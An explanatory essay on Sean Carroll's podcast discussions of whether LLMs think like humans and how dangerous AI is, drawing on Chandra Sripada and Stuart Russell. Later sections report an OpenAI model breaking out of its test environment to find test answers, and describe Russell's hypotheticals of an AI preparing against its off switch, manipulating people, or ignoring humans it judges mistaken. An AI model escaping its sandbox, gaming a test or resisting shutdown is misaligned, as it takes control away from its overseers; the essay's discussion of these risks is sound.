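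Psychologists can partly explain these effects in people. Readers get stuck on the horse sentence, for instance, because they settle on a structure as they read each word. Sripada inferred that LLMs have similar mechanisms. That is plausible, but different mechanisms can produce the same effect. A model might favour the beginning and end of a list because of how it handles word positions, which needn't resemble human memory.

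It therefore helps to look inside the models. Lewis studies which earlier words a transformer attends to as it reads a sentence. In "The problem in the classrooms were solved", the verb should agree with "problem", but "were" is plural, like "classrooms". People slow down at "were", and the model's attention spreads over both nouns. Sutton reports in *What AI is teaching us about the human mind*, a University of Michigan article, that these attention patterns predict how long readers' eyes will stay on particular words, although nobody trained the models to do that.

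Other researchers had found that larger models' predictions fit human reading times worse than smaller models' did, which counts against the idea that better models are more like us. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) examined predictions taken from models' inner layers instead of only their final output. With these, the larger models did as well as the smaller ones or better, so how humanlike a model appears depends partly on which layers are examined. Early layers matched quick eye movements, and later layers matched slower responses, including a brain signal that appears a fraction of a second after a word.

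### The crayon test

Sripada's favourite evidence was about fast and slow thinking. Fast thinking is automatic, as when you recognise a famous face. Slow thinking takes effort and can deal with new problems, such as multiplying large numbers in your head. Psychologists often study the two with the Stroop task, in which people see the word "red" printed in blue ink and have to name the ink's colour. Reading the word is automatic, so it interferes with naming the colour.

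An LLM, Sripada said, has something similar. Some answers are more or less stored in its weights, the numbers fixed by training, such as the fact that Michael Jordan played basketball. For others it has to work out from the prompt what to do. After "Albert Einstein is German, Mahatma Gandhi is Indian, Marie Curie is", it infers that the prompt wants a nationality. (Carroll, who knew where Curie was born, was going to say Polish.)

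Sripada's laboratory tested automatic habit against rule-following in Gemma 2B, a small model trained only to predict text. In the basic prompt, a crayon is red and the model has to complete a sentence giving its color, so the automatic answer is "red". The researchers then added a rule at the start that swaps red and blue, making the right answer "blue". They found that separate pathways in the model supported the automatic answer and the one that followed the rule. Strengthening the habit with further training had the effects they predicted. Making the rule very long, which would also burden a person, weakened the model's ability to follow it, but this hurt performance only when the rule and the habit conflicted.

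This is stronger evidence than a list of shared mistakes, because the researchers changed one process and checked the consequences. Sripada had once thought that evolution built the division between fast and slow thinking into the brain, but a version of it appeared in a model trained only to predict text.

Separate studies support parts of the result. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) used a Stroop-style test in which the prompt overrides a word's usual meaning. The usual meaning interfered in 71 per cent of 704 combinations of item and prompt in Gemma-2-2B, and in 61 per cent in a larger version also trained to follow instructions. People handle a conflicting Stroop item better if the previous item was conflicting too, and *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern in 12 of 13 models. The other model got everything right, so the test may have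 been too easy for it.

But researchers disagree about how human the division is and where it comes from. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) tested how repeating an item affects the response to it, and found two distinct modes in LLMs, with people falling between them. The second mode appeared after developers had trained the models to follow instructions, whereas Sripada attributes the division to prediction alone. *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure* (2026) treats LLMs as fast thinkers by design, because they have no explicit system of symbols and rules for slow thinking. Part of that dispute is about what should count as slow thinking. Sripada accepts anything that serves the same function, including the notes a model writes to itself before answering.

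### Why would LLMs end up like us?

One of the similarities Sripada describes is in how engineers designed the transformer. Cognitive scientists have long modelled the mind as a store of information plus a large set of if-then rules that update it. A robot making tea might have the rules "if the kettle is empty, fill it" and "if the water is cold, boil it", and it would cope even if someone added ice cubes. In a transformer, each layer keeps what the previous one produced and adds a change to it, so that *x* becomes *x* + *f*(*x*). The attention mechanism works like a set of graded rules, in which the better an earlier word matches the condition set by the current word, the more of its information gets added. Carroll asked whether LLMs had reinvented the human strategy. Sripada replied that people had designed this part, without knowing that cognitive scientists had already described it.

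For the parts that LLMs do learn, he borrowed the idea of contravariance from the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins. The harder a problem is, the fewer solutions it has, so different systems that solve a hard problem will probably solve it in similar ways. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some support. It reports that LLMs develop specialised parts, as human minds have, and suggests that this is a general principle of how intelligence organises itself. According to *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to critics, the computational linguist Philip Resnik doubts that contravariance carries over from vision to language, because language breaks down into very different subproblems.

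Sripada acknowledged an "embarrassment" for his view. A child may need about 100 million tokens of language to become fluent, while he estimated that an LLM needs 100 to 300 billion, one to three thousand times as much. He thought a few design improvements might close the gap, and that two minds could end up with the same contents even if one took far longer to acquire them. He may be right, but people's ability to learn from so little data is one of the main things a theory of human thought has to explain.

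### What did Carroll change his mind about?

In the introduction to the episode, Carroll said that he found Sripada "very persuasive" and that the conversation had "shifted my credences in important ways". He gave no numbers, and said he would shift them back if new evidence pointed the other way. He had always allowed that LLMs might have rediscovered human ways of thinking, and he now thought there was real evidence that they had done so in some important ways.

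This undercuts his 2023 claim that LLMs sound human without thinking like humans. It has less to do with the claim about world models. The crayon test shows how a model handles a conflict between a habit and a rule, but a model could do that in a human way and still represent hot skillets poorly. The result doesn't affect the argument about feelings and homeostasis, and Carroll said that human-like cognition wouldn't make LLMs conscious or responsible moral agents.

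He had also just denied that they are agents of any kind. In the August AMA he said that an agent needs at least some goals and the ability to think about how to achieve them. A dog is an agent because it will try something else when you block its path, whereas a ball rolling downhill won't look for another way down if you stop it. Carroll grouped LLMs with thermostats and bacteria as things that aren't agents. Yet in the same episode he described an OpenAI model that had got out of its test environment and broken into another computer to find the answers. That looks a lot like what the dog does, so his case that LLMs aren't agents has to rest on their having no goals of their own.

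## How dangerous do Carroll and his guests think AI is?

According to Stuart Russell, a machine without feelings or goals of its own can still be dangerous if it is very good at pursuing a goal that somebody gave it and that goal is even slightly wrong. In April 2020 he told Carroll on Mindscape that researchers had, from the start, built AI to find ways to achieve objectives that people supply, such as winning at Go or making money on the stock market. Russell calls this the standard model of AI and thinks it is an engineering mistake, because it relies on people to state their objectives perfectly.

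People rarely state their objectives completely. If you ask a taxi driver to take you to the airport, you don't mean that nothing else matters. If an earthquake brings down the Bay Bridge, you don't want the driver to plunge into the bay, or to make a 200-mile detour that gets you there an hour after your flight has left. A human driver understands this, but a machine has only the objective. King Midas had the same problem when he asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that.

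In Russell's modern version, you ask a very capable system to return carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial level. People's economic activity produces the carbon dioxide, so the simplest solution is to get rid of the people. If you add a rule against killing anyone, the system uses a social media campaign over several decades to persuade everyone that having children is immoral, and humanity dies out anyway. Each new rule prevents one bad solution but not the ones nobody has thought of.

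Russell compared the idea that we could just turn an AI off to planning to beat AlphaGo by playing a better move. A capable system would have prepared for the off switch, he said, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Having an objective that it can't achieve once it stops running would be reason enough to prepare, even without a survival instinct.

### Carroll asks for details

Carroll asked whether such a system would be a program, a robot, or something spread across the internet. Russell expected a composite system that drew on computing power from much of the cloud. He said it wouldn't need a body to do harm, since Hitler did most of his damage with words. As a familiar example, he suggested thinking of the fossil fuel industry as a profit-maximising algorithm with replaceable human parts, which is destroying the world while we fail to stop it.

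Carroll objected that nobody would call the fossil fuel industry superintelligent. He expected a superintelligence to have some self-awareness and to know what it was doing. Russell thought this was anthropomorphic. He also criticised what he took to be Steven Pinker and Melanie Mitchell's view that a sufficiently intelligent machine would naturally act for our benefit. He asked why it would favour us over Antarctic krill, which greatly outnumber us.

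Carroll agreed entirely with Russell on that point, but he wanted a vivid account of how AI would hurt us. Russell was reluctant to give one because he thought that if he described a scenario, someone would propose a rule against it, and things would go wrong in another way. A few thousand years ago, chimpanzees would have been right to worry about humans, even though they couldn't have worked out how humans would endanger them.

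This is a fair reason not to commit to any one scenario, but it gives a sceptic very little to check. AlphaGo has beaten the world's best players, so you can be confident of losing to it without knowing which move will beat you, but no machine has a comparable record of taking control away from people.

Russell didn't think the danger was close. He thought the AI of 2020 was about half a dozen major breakthroughs short of human level, and expected seriously risky systems towards the end of the century, later than most of his colleagues did. But he said that if astronomers found an asteroid likely to hit us in 60 or 70 years, we would start worrying now. His timetable already looks slow. He told Carroll that machine learning systems couldn't answer common-sense questions such as which animals could pick up a suitcase, but chatbots can now answer them.

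### A machine that isn't sure what you want

Russell's remedy is to give a machine the sole objective of bringing about the future people want, while leaving it uncertain about what that future is. He argues that such a machine would ask permission and let people turn it off without a special rule for either.

For example, a household robot might be considering an action whose value to you is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60. Doing nothing is worth 0.

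- If the robot acts at once, the result is worth 10 on average, which is halfway between −40 and +60.
- If it asks first, you veto the action whenever its worth is negative. That happens 40 per cent of the time and gives 0. The other 60 per cent of the time you agree, and the action is worth 30 on average, so asking yields 0.6 × 30 = 18.

The robot does better by 8 if it asks, because you have information it lacks. An off switch works the same way, by letting you veto whatever the robot is doing.

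The robot gains from asking only because it is uncertain. If it were sure the action was worth exactly 10, it would have no reason to ask, and a slight reason not to if asking wasted your time. It also has to trust your judgement. If you always gave the wrong answer, approving the harmful actions and vetoing the good ones, the average would be −8. If you are wrong a fraction *e* of the time, whatever the stakes, the average is 18 − 26*e*, which drops below 10 once you are wrong more than about 31 per cent of the time. A robot that thought people misjudged their own interests more often than that would expect to do better by ignoring them.

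Russell told Carroll that he had built systems like this, but only "in tiny little worlds", where a simulated human and a simulated robot move around a grid. The human leads the robot past a pit to show it where not to go. In some versions, the two develop a simple routine where the robot asks a question, gets a yes or no, and then does the right thing. Nobody programmed in these behaviours, which is encouraging, but a simulated human on a grid is much easier to understand than a real one.

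Carroll noticed that the robot was doing something like Bayesian inference, and asked whether such machines would "grow old and crotchety" as they became surer of what people want. Russell said that in a sense they would, but he doubted they would ever come close to certainty, because people don't know all their own preferences. He had never tried durian, which some people adore and others can't bear to be near, so he didn't know whether he would like it. Nobody has written down what colour people would like the sky to be, because nobody has ever changed it. And a Bayesian machine becomes certain only when it is right, as long as its starting beliefs allow for every set of preferences people might have.

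Russell admitted that this condition was "a tall order". The household robot example shows what can happen when the condition isn't met. If the robot starts out certain that the action is worth between 0 and 60, it expects a value of 30 whether or not it asks, so it has no reason to ask, even when the true value is −40.

Carroll then asked whether people have coherent preferences. Russell thought they were fairly consistent in how they rank outcomes, but he mentioned the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's finding that people remember an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end, rather than by adding up the pleasure and pain. If someone prefers pizza A to B, B to C, and C to A, no machine can satisfy them, though it can at least make sure they get a pizza. Russell was more worried that preferences change. He asked whether a machine should serve the person you are today or the one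 you will be tomorrow, and how to stop it from changing what people want into something easier to provide. He thought this was probably the hardest conceptual problem in his programme.

Carroll's last worry was that a superintelligent machine might rewrite its own goals. Russell said that researchers can prove a program will never overwrite certain parts of itself, but it is much harder to prove that it will never persuade a person to do it. Similarly, in computer security, engineers can prove that a protocol is secure, but a spy can still pick up the sound of the keyboard by bouncing a laser off an office window.

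Russell's remedy is therefore far from finished, as he made clear. His explanation of why a fixed objective is dangerous doesn't depend on it.

### Carroll's reasons not to worry about extinction

At the end of *AI Thinks Different*, three and a half years after he spoke to Russell, Carroll said that it wasn't very useful to worry too much about existential risks from AI. But he expected AI to change the world at least as much as smartphones had, and possibly as much as electricity had.

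As Carroll described it, the case for worrying is that AI will become so intelligent that we can't control it, so there is at least a tiny chance that it will wipe us out, and even a tiny chance of extinction is worth taking very seriously. He understood why extinction would matter so much, but he argued that there is also a tiny chance that AI will save us from nuclear war, biological warfare or climate change, which may be much more likely threats. In his view, being able to imagine an AI catastrophe doesn't show that AI is bad for the world overall.

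That is a good argument against stopping AI because of a tiny risk, but a weaker one against working to reduce the risk. If AI cut the chance of extinction from other causes from 3 per cent to 1 per cent but added 1 per cent of its own, building it would lower the total from about 3 per cent to about 2. Making it safer would lower the total further. Russell also expected enormous benefits. He estimated that using AI to give everyone on Earth the living standards of well-off people in the West would be worth about 13.5 thousand trillion dollars. He wanted to solve the control problem so that we could have those benefits.

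Carroll's reply about tiny chances doesn't answer people who think an AI catastrophe is much more likely. Leading AI researchers put the odds at 10 or 20 per cent, and sometimes far higher, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Those estimates could be badly wrong, and a catastrophe needn't mean extinction.

Carroll's "real argument" was against the idea of God-like intelligence. He thought that people were applying words that describe human beings, such as "intelligence" and "goals", to programs that lack human feelings and motivations. This misses Russell's version of the danger, which doesn't depend on a machine having feelings or ambitions. AlphaGo has neither, and you still can't outplay it. Carroll's summary of the case for worrying also left out Russell's main concern, that a machine might pursue a mistaken objective.

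Carroll made a better argument in the June 2026 AMA of Mindscape, where he said that intelligence isn't a single quantity, a point he had recently discussed with the psychologist Alison Gopnik. It is "spiky", so AI will be as good as people with PhDs at some things and not at others. If that is right, you can't tell who would win a struggle over the off switch just from knowing that a machine is "smarter than us". Russell had partly anticipated this in 2020, when he pointed out that chimpanzees have better short-term memories than we do and are still at our mercy. The danger depends on whether AI will be good at the particular things that would let it escape control, such as planning, persuasion and breaking into computers. Carroll has been wrong about AI's abilities before, since he said in the same answer that LLMs had become much more capable than he had expected.

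### Are instructions values?

Carroll also objected to the term "value alignment". The standard example of misalignment is an AI that is told to make as many paperclips as it can and converts the whole world into paperclips. Carroll said that telling a machine to make paperclips doesn't give it a value, because "Values are not instructions you can't help but follow." He draws on moral constructivism, the view that people construct morality by making their existing feelings and inclinations more systematic and rational. LLMs have no moral inclinations to work from. He was happy for researchers to try to stop AI from harming people, but thought they should call that AI safety.

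Carroll is right that "value alignment" can suggest giving the machine a conscience. But Russell's proposal doesn't require the machine to have any values, only to try to work out what people prefer. Russell is afraid of exactly the kind of instruction that a machine can't help but follow, so Carroll's distinction describes the problem quite well but doesn't make it less serious. "Safety" is also a broader word. A self-driving car with bad brakes is unsafe even if nothing is wrong with its objective, so researchers would still need a name for the narrower problem.

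A listener made a similar point in the comments on the episode, writing that LLMs may not have goals in the way that humans do, but "isn't that the whole point of talking about alignment?" Another agreed with Carroll that LLMs were "dumb parrots" but was "pretty sure" he was wrong about risk, because they were only an early sign of what better algorithms might do. This is a gap in Carroll's 2023 argument, which he based on the LLMs of the time although he was sure that very different kinds of AI would come later. But according to a third listener, the podcast *Decoding the Gurus* discussed the episode for much longer than the episode itself had lasted, and found almost nothing wrong with it.

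### Would regulating today's AI prevent the worst?

Carroll was more worried about harms that AI was already causing. Besides misinformation and fakery, he mentioned programs that help decide whether people are sick and whether they should get parole, a job or health insurance. These programs are usually pretty good, but they make mistakes. He argued that regulating these things carefully will make us better at controlling AI in general, which will also deal with the existential risks.

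One of Russell's own stories supports him. In the "flash crash", stock-trading algorithms interacted in a way that nobody fully understands and wiped a trillion dollars off the market in about 20 minutes. Nobody had foreseen this failure, but the market's built-in circuit breakers, an ordinary safety measure, contained it by letting people halt trading and undo the trades.

But the trading algorithms didn't try to get around the circuit breakers, and Russell expects that a more capable system would. You can't learn whether some other system would disable its off switch by checking a hiring program for bias. Carroll's approach would probably help, because regulators would gain experience and developers would get used to outside scrutiny, but it isn't enough if the most dangerous systems fail in ways that today's don't.

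### Natural human stupidity

In June 2026 a listener, Rob Gebeloff, asked Carroll whether he had become more worried about existential risk now that AI agents could carry out complex tasks and even hire people online. Carroll said he still hadn't heard what the risk was. He had asked Russell much the same thing six years earlier.

Carroll had heard two kinds of AI risk scenario. In one, AI is so intelligent that it somehow outwits us. He called this shallow because it doesn't consider what it would mean for an AI to have motivations or make plans. In the other, people foolishly put AI in charge of things it can't handle. He found this "perfectly plausible" and said it was already happening. Planes might crash, people might lose their bank accounts, and companies might go under after replacing their staff. But he didn't see how any of this could eliminate the human race, and he thought nuclear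 weapons and biological threats were much bigger dangers.

Russell's scenario fits neither description, because people mistakenly give the machine the wrong objective and the machine causes a disaster by pursuing it competently.

Later in the same AMA, another listener asked what was most likely to cause human extinction. Carroll again said it wasn't AI. He didn't think extinction was very realistic in any scenario, and wanted people to pay more attention to disasters that might kill millions or billions. His disagreement with the researchers in the Axios article is therefore smaller than it looks, since someone who gives a 10 per cent chance of "catastrophe" may be including disasters that fall short of extinction.

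In August, Carroll answered a listener who asked how he pictured the world in five and ten years, and whether he was an optimist. He declined to make a firm forecast, but said AI would matter at least as much as cell phones and perhaps far more. He said he didn't know whether he was an optimist, and couldn't think of another technology in his lifetime with such powerful uses and misuses, or one where so many people had trouble telling the two apart.

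He gave the example of a professor at Brown University who found that students who would once have averaged about 70 per cent on take-home exams were suddenly getting 95. When the professor moved the next exam into the classroom, several students dropped the course, and only two or three of about 50 did as well as before. Carroll blamed the students, but also blamed universities for telling them the goal was to get good grades. He no longer sets take-home exams.

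Carroll's language about danger was stronger than in 2023. He now called AI "very, very, very dangerous", but only because of "good old natural human stupidity". He was talking about the OpenAI model that had broken out of its test environment, which some people took as proof that AI is dangerous. Carroll pointed out that OpenAI had turned off safeguards that would have prevented the breakout, to be a bit more efficient. He said there will be disasters because people will let AI out of its box, not because it will become superintelligent and talk its way out.

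The incident supports Carroll's view of the cause, since people removed the protection. It also fits Russell's argument, because the model was supposed to pass a test and got the answers in a way its developers didn't want, without needing anything like human feelings. The incident doesn't show that the model would have resisted being shut down, and it is very far from a threat to humanity.

Russell's argument also centers on human error, but he and Carroll worry about different errors. Carroll gives examples of carelessness, such as turning off safeguards or replacing staff with a program that can't do their jobs. Russell thinks that even careful people can't write down everything they want, so he would design the machine to allow for mistakes in its instructions.
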